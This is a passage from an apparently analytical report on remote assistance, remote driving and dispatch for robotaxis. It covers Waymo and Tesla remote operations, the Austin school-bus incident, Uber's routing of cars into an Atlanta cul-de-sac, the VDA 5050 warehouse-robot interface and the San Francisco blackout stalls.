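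The assistant can answer some requests with a single click, such as, in Gizmodo's example, whether the street the car is about to turn into is closed. For a harder problem, the assistant may suggest a manoeuvre, such as pulling into a driveway to let other vehicles pass. Advice arrives within seconds on average. The ADS remains in charge of the car in the meantime, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

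Waymo says it designed the ADS to reject any suggested path that is unsafe under current conditions, and that it tests this in every software release. In one example, a remote assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

The car can check a path fairly easily by comparing it with what its sensors detect along the route. A yes-or-no answer is harder to check, because the car may have requested it when its own evidence was inconclusive. The letter doesn't explain how the ADS would recognise a wrong answer.

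Waymo's Event Response Team, the senior staff who handle collisions and other emergencies, also has a tool that goes beyond advice. They can use it to prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. The tool is hard to reconcile with the company's general account, because a person decides that the car will move and the letter doesn't specify whether the ADS may refuse.

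### A takeover at Tesla

At Tesla, either the ADS or a passenger can ask for help. Requests join a queue, and operators may connect only to the car the company's software assigns them. According to Tesla's letter of 26 March, the data that pass between car and operator include video, audio and telemetry.

At Tesla, one remote operator can both redirect the trip and move the car. The operator can talk to the passenger, advise the car or change its path. The operator can also send one-off commands to nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, reboot a system, or change the destination.

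The operator takes direct control only after trying everything else. The letter is inconsistent about how slow the car must be, allowing a takeover at 2 mph or less in one place and only from a standstill in another. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health, and the ADS must grant access. The operator then drives, with limited acceleration and a maximum speed of 10 mph. Under SAE International's definitions this is remote driving, although Tesla says that its cars are not remotely driven "under normal operations".

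Tesla has a good reason to let remote staff drive its cars. They can move a car out of a bad position at once, without waiting for a firefighter or technician to reach it. Remote staff who can only advise the car cannot guarantee this.

Tesla says far less about how control returns to the ADS. It calls the takeover temporary and limited in scope, but does not say who ends it, what the ADS checks before it resumes, or whether the ADS can brake against the operator's wishes. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes shared control, in which an emergency braking system overrides a remote driver who is about to hit something. If Tesla's cars have such a system, it has not always worked.

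Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator in control to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. The third car was leaving a dead-end road in Houston in May 2026 when it struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla wrote in its narrative of that crash that the automated driving system "was being supported remotely", but listed the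 driver as remote on the form.

At any company, every remote intervention in the crash reports will have ended in a collision, because an intervention without one doesn't produce a report. Electrek nonetheless finds this pattern telling in Tesla's case. Tesla has not said how many takeovers there have been, so three crashes could mean a high rate or a low one. The crashes show that a 10 mph cap makes a remote driver's mistakes less damaging but doesn't prevent them. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for clearing a lane on a fast road, so it only loosely resembles the Houston recovery, to which Electrek compares it.

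eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis also have a safety operator in the front passenger seat. In California, Tesla uses human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators, according to a filing of 13 February with the state's Public Utilities Commission, reported in Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*. The system there is at SAE Level 2, so the person in the car must supervise it throughout. Tesla argued in the filing that having both drivers and remote operators makes its service more reliable than Waymo's, and, according to TechSpot, that remote help is a safeguard common to the whole industry. The comparison with Waymo is weak evidence about remote operators, because a driver at the wheel could deal with most of the same problems without them.

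### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo therefore employs or contracts far more than 70. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States.

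Waymo has about 3,000 cars and one remote assistant on duty for every 43 of them, which limits how much human help the cars can receive. Waymo provides 400,000 paid trips a week, so if every assistant worked without a pause, each trip could have 106 seconds of a person's time. People are therefore not driving the cars for whole trips. But if each answer took ten seconds, the same staff could handle about ten requests per trip, so the staffing figure is compatible both with cars that rarely need help and with cars that request it every few minutes. The figure also doesn't show what would happen if many cars requested help at once.

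*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a staff report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on replies from seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, its internal procedures and any list of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, calling these confidential business information whose release would help competitors. Tesla gave similar reasons and also left out its latency figures.

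Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would mislead, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. Waymo could address this by also publishing how many answers changed what a car did, and how many of those were wrong. Motional, a smaller company, was a little more open. It said that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, and that its staff had never contributed to a crash or near miss, but it didn't give the total number of interactions.

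The replies give more detail on training. Waymo's assistants practise on recordings of real events, shadow experienced colleagues and take a separate test for each type of request. They retrain every six months, and an assistant who makes a mistake stops live work until they have had further training. Tesla's operators train in a classroom and behind the wheel, then rehearse in simulations before a team lead approves them. Hours vary across the industry. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work in a shift, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

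In 2025, Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote work. TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's centres and compared Waymo's practice with AVSC's guidance. It assessed whether the work counted as remote assistance and whether Waymo followed its own processes. However, a centre can follow its processes and still give wrong answers, and Waymo does not report an error rate in its letter.

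Tesla requires its operators to have held a US driving licence for at least three years. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a Philippine licence and training in US road rules. Senator Edward J. Markey's office calls the lack of a US licence an unprecedented safety risk because these workers influence how cars behave on American roads. The objection has some force for questions about local law, such as what a driver must do near a school bus. Training could address it, but only the withheld error rates would show whether Waymo's training does.

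### Delay in remote driving

A delay of a few tenths of a second matters far more to a person steering than to one answering a question. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Senator Edward J. Markey's office points out that the second figure is two-thirds higher and treats it as proof that distance matters. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more, since its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The dispute matters little for yes-or-no questions, because the assistant needs seconds to look and respond. A light can change or a pedestrian can step out in that time, whichever country the assistant is in.

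A remote driver continuously watches video from the car and sends commands back, and both take time to travel. Suppose these two delays total 0.3 seconds, and the driver needs 1 second to notice an obstacle and press the brake. The car then travels for 1.3 seconds before it starts braking. The table also shows the braking distance at a deceleration of 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking begins | Braking distance | Total |
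|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 5.8 m | 2.5 m | 8.3 m |
| 30 mph | 17.4 m | 22.5 m | 39.9 m |

Most of the distance a car travels before braking comes from human reaction time, which would also delay a driver in the car. The connection delay adds 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. That may be enough to hit a fence, though nobody has published evidence that delay caused any of Tesla's crashes. Poor visibility or an operator's misjudgement could explain them just as well.

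The real delay may be longer. Motional gave figures of 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 milliseconds from operator to car, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds one way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Its concern about the companies' figures is therefore better founded for Tesla, which supplied no figures, than for the others, whose cars steer and brake themselves.

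### When the connection fails

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, assume that no company can guarantee a mobile connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic outside the company's control. In their example, a car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and requests help. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer help, and the onboard automated driving system (ADS) was never designed to work there, so what the car does next is undefined.

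From earlier simulations, several of the same researchers concluded that braking in a straight line, the obvious fallback when a remotely driven car loses its connection, could be unsafe on an urban road with a human driver behind. A rear-end collision was likely even at the deceleration a human driver might use. Other researchers propose that the remote driver keep a clear corridor ahead, long enough for the car to stop in, but this does not protect the driver behind.

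Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule that a company should allow remote driving or remote assistance only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a separate, dedicated onboard system. The connection can then fail without creating an unreasonable risk. However, remote staff could no longer help everywhere the ADS cannot continue, and the separate system would need to interpret the roadworks well enough to stop sensibly in them. This resembles the choice between a simple fallback and a capable one for an onboard checker. The proposal is a conceptual argument with a worked example, and nobody has yet shown that such a system can be built cheaply. Ole Hans, who worked on this paper and on the comparison with Walter, is employed by Vay, a remote-driving company.

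Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This is reassuring if the car had only requested confirmation of its planned action, but less so if it had requested help because its software could not interpret the street. Waymo says in its letter that both kinds of request occur.

Tesla verifies the connection before a takeover, but does not explain in its letter what the car does if the connection fails during one. The speed cap is probably the best protection against such a failure. At 10 mph a car can stop in 2.5 metres and just over a second, which gives a following driver much less to react to than a stop from 30 mph. Simply stopping may be good enough on a quiet street, but it is hardly adequate on a level crossing.

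### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, which under Texas law require drivers to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the sequence of events.

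The Waymo was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. There was no crash, and the investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

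NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a news report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The January incident came a month later. Audacy reports another incident on 25 March, which the investigators are also reviewing.

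The ADS formally had final control on East Oltorf Street because it could have rejected the assistant's answer. But the car had stopped correctly by itself, and it left because of that answer. The power to reject advice is of little use when the car cannot independently tell that the advice is wrong, or gives its own evidence too little weight.

How much weight the car should give an assistant's answer depends partly on how sure the car already is and how often assistants are wrong. Suppose the car's sensors put the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. If an assistant answers "No" and the car moves off, there is still about a 16% chance that it is passing a loading bus. Waymo has published neither number, so the real risk could be much lower or higher. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped after a "Yes", but let it move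 after a "No" only if its own evidence also suggested that the bus wasn't loading. Cars would sometimes wait behind a parked bus, which seems a small drawback outside a school.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office uses the school bus case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The case is fair evidence about Waymo but weaker evidence about the other companies. Zoox made the strongest promise, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", and no comparable incident has tested it. The senator's office also asks whether the remote assistant lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. Both seem unlikely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus had its stop arms out both when the car stopped and when it left.

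Remote staff can also help after something goes wrong. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant at the Novi centre called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

Accountability is simpler in Austin than it would be if several companies ran the fleet, because Waymo developed the driving software, operates the cars, supervises the assistants, including those its contractors employ, and carried out the recall. An assistant who gives a wrong answer may lose certification, but the company has to explain the outcome to the investigators.

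In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, is more concerned with a decision that no remote assistant could make. He asks when a company should stop operating once it has proof that its software is breaking the rules of the road. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay off the streets during the hours when school buses run, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo says that it cares deeply about road safety and will keep working with the district and the investigators, and in its letter to Markey it claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. A good overall record is a reason to keep the cars running in general, but it doesn't explain why they had to run past school buses before Waymo had fixed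 a known fault. The school district couldn't require a pause, even though one of a few hours a day would have needed no judgement from the software or from anyone in Michigan.

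## When the dispatcher is not the maker: ride-hailing platforms and warehouse fleets

The Austin school district could not take Waymo's cars off the road while school buses were running, but Uber might have been able to. Passengers in Austin can book a driverless Waymo only through Uber, which picks the car. In December 2025, Uber contacted Waymo about cars that had passed stopped school buses, according to the trade publication Just Auto, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Uber's contract with Waymo may have allowed it to hold the cars back for a few hours a day, but neither company has published the contract.

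### Who does what in Austin and Atlanta

When Waymo and Uber announced their service, Waymo (2024) described how they would divide the work. Uber dispatches, cleans and repairs the cars and runs the depots. Waymo tests and operates the driving system and provides roadside assistance and "certain rider support functions". Uber contracts the depot work to Avomo, whose duties in Austin include inspections and charging, according to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*. Passengers in Austin unlock the car and start the trip in Uber's app, and can reach human support in the app or inside the car.

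| Job | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning trips | Uber | Joint announcement |
| Cleaning, charging, inspection, repair | Uber, through Avomo | Joint announcement and press |
| Driving | Waymo's ADS | Joint announcement |
| Helping a stranded car | Waymo | Joint announcement |
| Supporting passengers | Both, in unpublished shares | Joint announcement and press |
| Choosing where empty cars wait | Probably Uber | Unnamed sources |
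| Taking a car out of service | Waymo, at least in bad weather | Unnamed sources |

The evidence on where cars wait and when they are withdrawn comes from a reported dispute between Waymo and Uber. Reuters' *Waymo explores ending Uber partnership* (2026) says that Waymo objected to the routing and cleanliness of its cars, and that Uber objected to cars suddenly becoming unavailable in bad weather. Reuters was relaying a Financial Times report that it could not verify. If the report is right, Uber can dispatch only the cars that Waymo leaves in service, and Waymo has limited say over where Uber sends them.

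Waymo and Uber have not made public several terms that would settle such a dispute. They have declined to disclose how they share revenue, and they have not published the conditions under which Waymo may withdraw a car or Uber may refuse to use one, or how they divide liability after a crash. They also have not described the instructions sent to the car. Uber's responsibility for a badly chosen street depends on whether it sends only an address or also chooses some of the streets along the way.

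An earlier arrangement in Phoenix was much smaller, with just over a dozen dedicated vehicles. From 2023, Uber offered these Waymo cars for both passenger trips and food deliveries (Insurance Journal, *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix*, 2026). Uber said the programme ended because the contract ran out (Quartz, 2026). Waymo then returned the cars to its own Phoenix fleet, which passengers book through its app (company statement in Reuters, *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*, 2026). The cars changed dispatcher but stayed in the same city and kept the same maker's driving system, which is good practical evidence that dispatching and driving separate as cleanly as SAE International's taxonomy suggests.

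Two dispatchers may find it harder to share the same cars. Waymo plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, and Uber expects to keep offering the cars until at least May 2028, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, so both would serve the same cities during those months. If both can call on the same car, one may try to send it to the airport while the other tries to send it to a stadium, and the automated driving system (ADS) has no basis for choosing between them. Giving each dispatcher its own cars, as in Phoenix, avoids the conflict but leaves some cars idle while passengers wait on the other app. The companies have not announced which method they will use.

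Waymo's stated reason for the change also concerns dispatch. Uber's app sends a human driver when no Waymo is nearby, so a passenger who wants a driverless car may not get one. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the arrangement "a little bit of a crapshoot", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Uber says it offered to add a dedicated robotaxi option and that Waymo declined. A dispatcher can therefore determine how much work a maker's cars get without controlling how they drive.

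### Empty cars on Battleview Drive

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in north-west Atlanta, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning round at the end and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV, a local station, that 50 cars had come through between six and seven one morning. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026) describes a video of 13 cars in ten minutes and reports that the traffic had been building for about two months. Complaints to Waymo, the state transport department and local representatives had no effect at first. Somebody then put a plastic children's traffic sign at the entrance to the street, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn round.

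Waymo apologised and said it and its fleet partner had dealt with the routing. It told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*) that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, but did not explain why they went to a cul-de-sac. The Financial Times' sources later said Uber was responsible for routing the cars. Infobae, in *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026), relays a trade report that Waymo blamed Uber's routing technology, but found no details from either company.

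The cars seem to have driven competently until the sign went up. The street was open and presumably inside their operational design domain, so the driving software had no obvious reason to refuse the trip. There are at least two possible explanations for why the cars went there. Uber may have given them a waiting place in or near Battleview Drive, or it may have given them one elsewhere and Waymo's route planner may have picked the cul-de-sac as somewhere to turn round. Both would look the same to a resident, and only the instructions would show which company made the choice. Warehouse operators already have a published format for such instructions.

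### How VDA 5050 separates the dispatcher from the robot

VDA 5050 is a set of messages through which one control system can direct mobile robots from many makers. The German industry associations for carmakers (VDA) and mechanical engineering (VDMA) maintain it. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), dated March 2026. It follows version 2.1.0 from May 2024 and, according to VDA (2026), is the first to take account of key characteristics of robots that navigate freely.

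The interface lets each side choose its own methods. IFL's *What is the VDA 5050?* explains that it standardises the content of orders and of the robot's feedback, while makers can still use their own proprietary capabilities. IFL, an institute in Karlsruhe, leads the technical development. Most of the communication uses three types of message.

- An order lists a series of places, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. The controller marks each one as released or not yet released.
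- An instant action is a command for the robot to carry out at once, outside the sequence of the order. Examples are pausing, resuming and cancelling the order.
- A state message goes the other way. The robot reports its position, the last node it reached, what remains of its order, any errors, and whether its safety equipment has stopped it.

Suppose a controller sends a robot from a loading bay to a packing station. The route has five nodes and passes over a crossing that other robots use. The controller releases the first three nodes and announces the other two without releasing them.

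| Node | Place | First order | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loading bay | Released | Already passed |
| 2 | Aisle | Released | Already passed |
| 3 | Waiting point before the crossing | Released | Start of the update |
| 4 | Crossing | Announced | Released |
| 5 | Packing station | Announced | Released |

The released part is called the base, and the announced part is called the horizon. The robot may drive to node 3 but must stop there unless the controller has released more by then. To extend the base, the controller sends an update with the same order number and a higher update number. The update starts at node 3 so that it joins the existing base.

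The update can arrive before the robot has to slow down. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If the nodes are 6 metres apart, it would start braking for node 3 about 7.25 seconds after passing node 1. It can continue at full speed if the release arrives before then, and is briefly delayed otherwise.

Now suppose another robot has broken down on the crossing. The controller withholds the update, so the first robot waits at node 3. This keeps it off the crossing without the controller steering, braking or sending a stop command. The controller can also replace nodes 4 and 5 with a detour, because it has not yet given the robot permission to go there. It cannot revise the released part in the same way. To stop the robot before node 3, it has to send an instant action to pause the robot or cancel the order, and the message has to arrive in time.

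The controller must also choose carefully where a release ends. If it had released node 4 but not node 5, the robot would have stopped in the middle of the crossing.

The controller commands the route and can stop the robot by leaving nodes unreleased. The robot's own software handles the movement, and its sensors can stop it for a person in the aisle even if the controller has released the nodes ahead. The robot therefore moves only if both the controller and its own software allow it. When the network fails, the robot finishes the released part of its route and waits. A Waymo car that loses contact with its remote assistants can keep driving, because it doesn't need them to release each stretch of road.

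A long released part, or base, lets the robot run smoothly through gaps in the wireless network but commits the controller further ahead. Shortening the base keeps more decisions open, but the robot then stops more often when messages arrive late. VDA leaves the operator responsible for choices like this, since its published text is non-binding and the disclaimer makes any party that applies it responsible for using it correctly in each case.

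### Giving authority to whichever side sees better

Withholding a release helps only if the controller knows what lies at the next node. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a case in which the controller is wrong about the equipment ahead and the design shifts authority to the vehicle. The paper calls each side's stored picture of the site its world model. The controller's model covers the whole site but may be partly out of date, while the vehicle's covers only its surroundings but is continuously updated by its sensors. In most systems, however, designers decide in advance whether the controller or the vehicle has authority.

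The proposed framework, WMARF, reassigns authority during operation based on the equipment the vehicle is approaching, such as a conveyor or handling station, and on two properties of the controller's information about that equipment.

| Controller's information | Equipment reports its state in detail | Equipment reports little |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and consistent | The vehicle follows the controller | The vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
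| Stale or inconsistent | The vehicle trusts its own sensors and flags the problem | The vehicle halts and waits for clearance |

Authority passes from the controller to the vehicle when the vehicle comes within a set distance of the equipment, its sensors disagree with the controller by more than a set amount, the controller's last update is too old, or the equipment is manual or only partly automated. It returns to the controller when the interaction ends or the vehicle detects a deadlock. Both sides acknowledge each transfer, which prevents each from leaving control to the other. The program that decides when to transfer authority runs beside the existing controller and never moves a vehicle itself.

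Markaj and colleagues also sort deadlocks by who held authority when movement stopped. In the first type, nobody had it. In the second, a transfer had begun but the receiving side had not acknowledged it. In the third, each side acted reasonably on its own information, but the two sides' information was incompatible. This classification is useful to investigators because they could not tell a crowded site from a failed handover if the log showed only two stationary vehicles at a conveyor.

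The researchers tested the framework in one simulated scenario. A controller sends two vehicles to the same transfer point, which is still moving mechanically. The point's interface doesn't report this, so the controller treats the point as ready. Under fixed authority, the second vehicle commits after 12 seconds and neither transfer completes. With the framework, the first vehicle comes close enough at 7 seconds to take over the decision. Its sensors correct the controller's information, the controller holds back the second vehicle, and both transfers finish. The researchers repeated the run with VDA 5050 messages, using the pause and resume commands to hold the second vehicle, and got the same result without changing the core of the program.

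The repetition shows that the framework can work through a standard interface, but it isn't independent evidence that the framework prevents deadlocks, since the scenario was the same. Markaj and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds by hand and assumed that the deciding program was reliable. They also compared the framework only with a controller that relied on its old information. A more careful controller could have released the route only as far as a waiting point until it received a fresh report. That might have prevented the same deadlock without transferring authority, though perhaps with longer waits. It would not have been enough where the equipment never reports its true state. They leave a comparison of delays and deadlock rates for later work.

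The problem on Battleview Drive in Atlanta was the number of cars. Each car correctly detected an open street with room to turn, but no single car could observe for long how many there were. The dispatcher's records would have shown this. Giving the cars authority because their sensor data was fresher would not have helped. Authority belongs with whoever has the best information about the particular problem, and in Atlanta that was the dispatcher or the residents, though the residents had no channel into the system.

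### A named person for each robot, task and site

A dispatcher with excellent information may still lack permission. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, distinguish what a robot can do from what somebody has authorised it to do in a particular place, and propose three layers of evidence.

1. A laboratory tests whether the robot's AI model respects physical safety limits. The benchmark for this layer comes from Google DeepMind.
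2. An independent reviewer tests the complete robot, including whether it recognises when it should refuse a request.
3. The operator of the site and a named responsible person apply for a grant, which covers one robot, one class of task and one site.

The third layer bears most directly on dispatch. A robot may hold a grant to move goods in a warehouse but have none for a care home, even if its test results are identical. Evidence from an institution cannot justify a grant for a private household. A grant starts as provisional and becomes firmer through supervised work. If the robot's performance falls below the required level, the system automatically suspends the grant and lowers the robot's permitted autonomy.

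The paper's example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts under supervision and can gain more autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also have followed its prescribed fallback steps at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved serious incidents.

These thresholds are weaker than they look. The limit allows exactly one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, a robot that needs them at twice the allowed rate would still have about a 41% chance of passing, and a robot exactly at the limit would have about a 26% chance of failing. Telling the two apart reliably would take several times as many hours. Eide and Holt describe the values as proposals that nobody has validated, and the care-home scores as illustrative. The preprint reports no field test and has not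 been peer reviewed. Wybe Labs, the company behind it, also wrote the schemes for the second and third layers.

A recorded grant is still worth considering apart from those numbers. If Atlanta had required one, carrying a passenger and waiting empty for the next booking could have counted as separate tasks. The record would have named whoever decided to send empty cars to residential streets at dawn, and residents would have known whom to call. The paper's rules also suspend a grant after a near miss. One resident told reporters about two near misses, involving a cat and a dog on a lead. If the rules counted animals, and if anyone had recorded her complaint, the permission for Battleview Drive might have been suspended before the cars attracted national attention.

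The paperwork would suit a robotaxi fleet poorly, however. If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars needed its own 400 supervised hours, the fleet would need 1.2 million hours for one task in one city. Cars that run the same software share most of their faults, so testing each car separately would repeat much of the work. A grant covering a fleet for a given task and area would make more sense, with individual records only for things that differ between cars, such as damage or a missed inspection.

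### What carries over to public roads

The distinction between released and announced stretches should work fairly well for ride-hailing too. A dispatcher could send a car its whole route but release only the part before a street that may be closed. Numbered orders and updates would be even easier to adopt, because they require no change in how the car drives. In Atlanta, they would have recorded what Uber asked for and when, and what Waymo's software added.

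Stopping a vehicle safely is harder on public roads than in a warehouse. A warehouse designer can put a waiting point before every crossing, and a robot that waits there for ten minutes delays only the site's own work. A car that reaches the end of the road its dispatcher has released to it may stop in a live lane or in front of a fire station, creating the obstruction the dispatcher was trying to prevent. Releases on public roads would therefore have to end where a car may legally and safely wait, and a busy street may have no such place for several hundred metres.

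The network also matters more at higher speeds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so it would need that much released road to drive through a 30-second gap in coverage without slowing. If a fire crew closed the street 200 metres ahead during the gap, the dispatcher would already have released that stretch and could not take it back, so the car would have to recognise the closure by itself. Short releases suit a closed site with dependable wireless coverage, but a car on a public road needs enough freedom to act on its own when it loses contact.

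Perhaps the largest difference is that a warehouse has one operator, with authority over the layout, the robots and the people who enter. VDA 5050 assumes one control system for a mixed fleet. A city may have several robotaxi companies with separate dispatchers, as well as buses, delivery riders and private cars. Two dispatchers could each send a car to the same empty parking bay without knowing about the other's order. Neither could reserve the bay, so the cars would have to resolve the conflict as ordinary traffic does. A common message format would help a city read both companies' records, but it would not make either dispatcher responsible for the street.

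Ride-hailing also has no obvious counterpart to the site operator who applies for a grant. The city owns many of the streets but doesn't run the cars. Residents of Battleview Drive use their street every day but cannot authorise or forbid traffic on it. Uber and Waymo run the service and have a commercial interest in keeping their permission broad.

### Who answers for a sound car in the wrong place

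A car can be mechanically sound and drive correctly but still be somewhere it should not be. Who could have prevented the mistake depends partly on why the car should not be there.

| Why the car should not be there | Who was best placed to know | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The street is outside the operational design domain | The maker | The ADS, by refusing the destination |
| A fire crew has just closed the street | The fire service | The dispatcher, if the crew could reach it, or the ADS, if it recognised the closure |
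| The street is private | The dispatcher or the maker, from map data | Either company, by excluding the street |
| Too many cars have gone to the same street | The dispatcher | The dispatcher, by sending them elsewhere |

A dispatcher should be responsible for the result if it alone had the information and the choice. So Uber would be responsible for the cars on Battleview Drive if it chose that street as the waiting place and the cars just went where they were sent, but Waymo would be responsible if its route planner chose the cul-de-sac on the way to somewhere else. Responsibility is harder to assign on private roads. Artvoice reports that residents of a nearby townhouse development complained about cars using theirs. The dispatcher should not have sent a car there without permission, but a maker whose maps mark the road as private could also have programmed the software not to enter it.

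The ADS's ability to refuse a trip is a useful second check, though it has limited use for assigning blame. The ADS should refuse to drive on a street outside its design domain, but it cannot determine why a dispatcher wants a car on an ordinary street. Requiring it to screen every trip by purpose would blur the division between driving and dispatch and give the maker a veto over the dispatcher's business.

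The opposite approach is to make one company answer to the public for everything and let it recover the cost from its partner. The public would have one company to complain to, and the two companies could settle disputes over routing logs between themselves. Waymo took that role in practice in Atlanta, where its name was on the cars and it issued the apology. California follows the same approach by sending its notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

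Under this approach, the dispatcher may have little reason to change. If Waymo receives the complaints and pays the penalties while Uber chooses where the cars wait, Uber will take more care only if their contract passes some of the cost on to it. The contract is secret, so regulators and residents cannot tell whether it does. Another option is a licence like Britain's operator licence, which makes a separate party answerable for running the service. A licence for the dispatcher could leave the maker's duty to the public in place. It could require the dispatcher to record each order's time, destination and any later changes, and to produce those records when a car turns up where it should not be.

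## When a whole fleet stops: San Francisco and Wuhan

A fault that many cars share can block roads across a whole city, unlike the thirteen empty cars that turned round in an Atlanta cul-de-sac and were a nuisance to one street. On 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights all over San Francisco, and remote staff had more requests than they could answer. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. If press reports are right, they had completely lost contact with the company's computers.

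### Dark signals in San Francisco

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights also failed. Waymo had prepared its automated driving system (ADS) to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, according to the company's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

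Sometimes, however, the ADS requested confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors examined the failure at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout but had more trouble as the outage continued into the evening. He attributed the trouble to the scale of the outage combined with the system's caution at fully dark junctions.

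Waymo's data, which it had earlier tried to withhold as a trade secret, show 1,593 stops in the affected area, each lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The figure counts stops, although KQED and SFCTA both write of more than 1,500 robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. That averages about two stops per car. There was roughly one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

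In videos that Fortune describes, some cars stopped before the junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it and forced drivers to swerve. SFCTA counts at least three Waymo cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

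### Thirty-one calls and a text message

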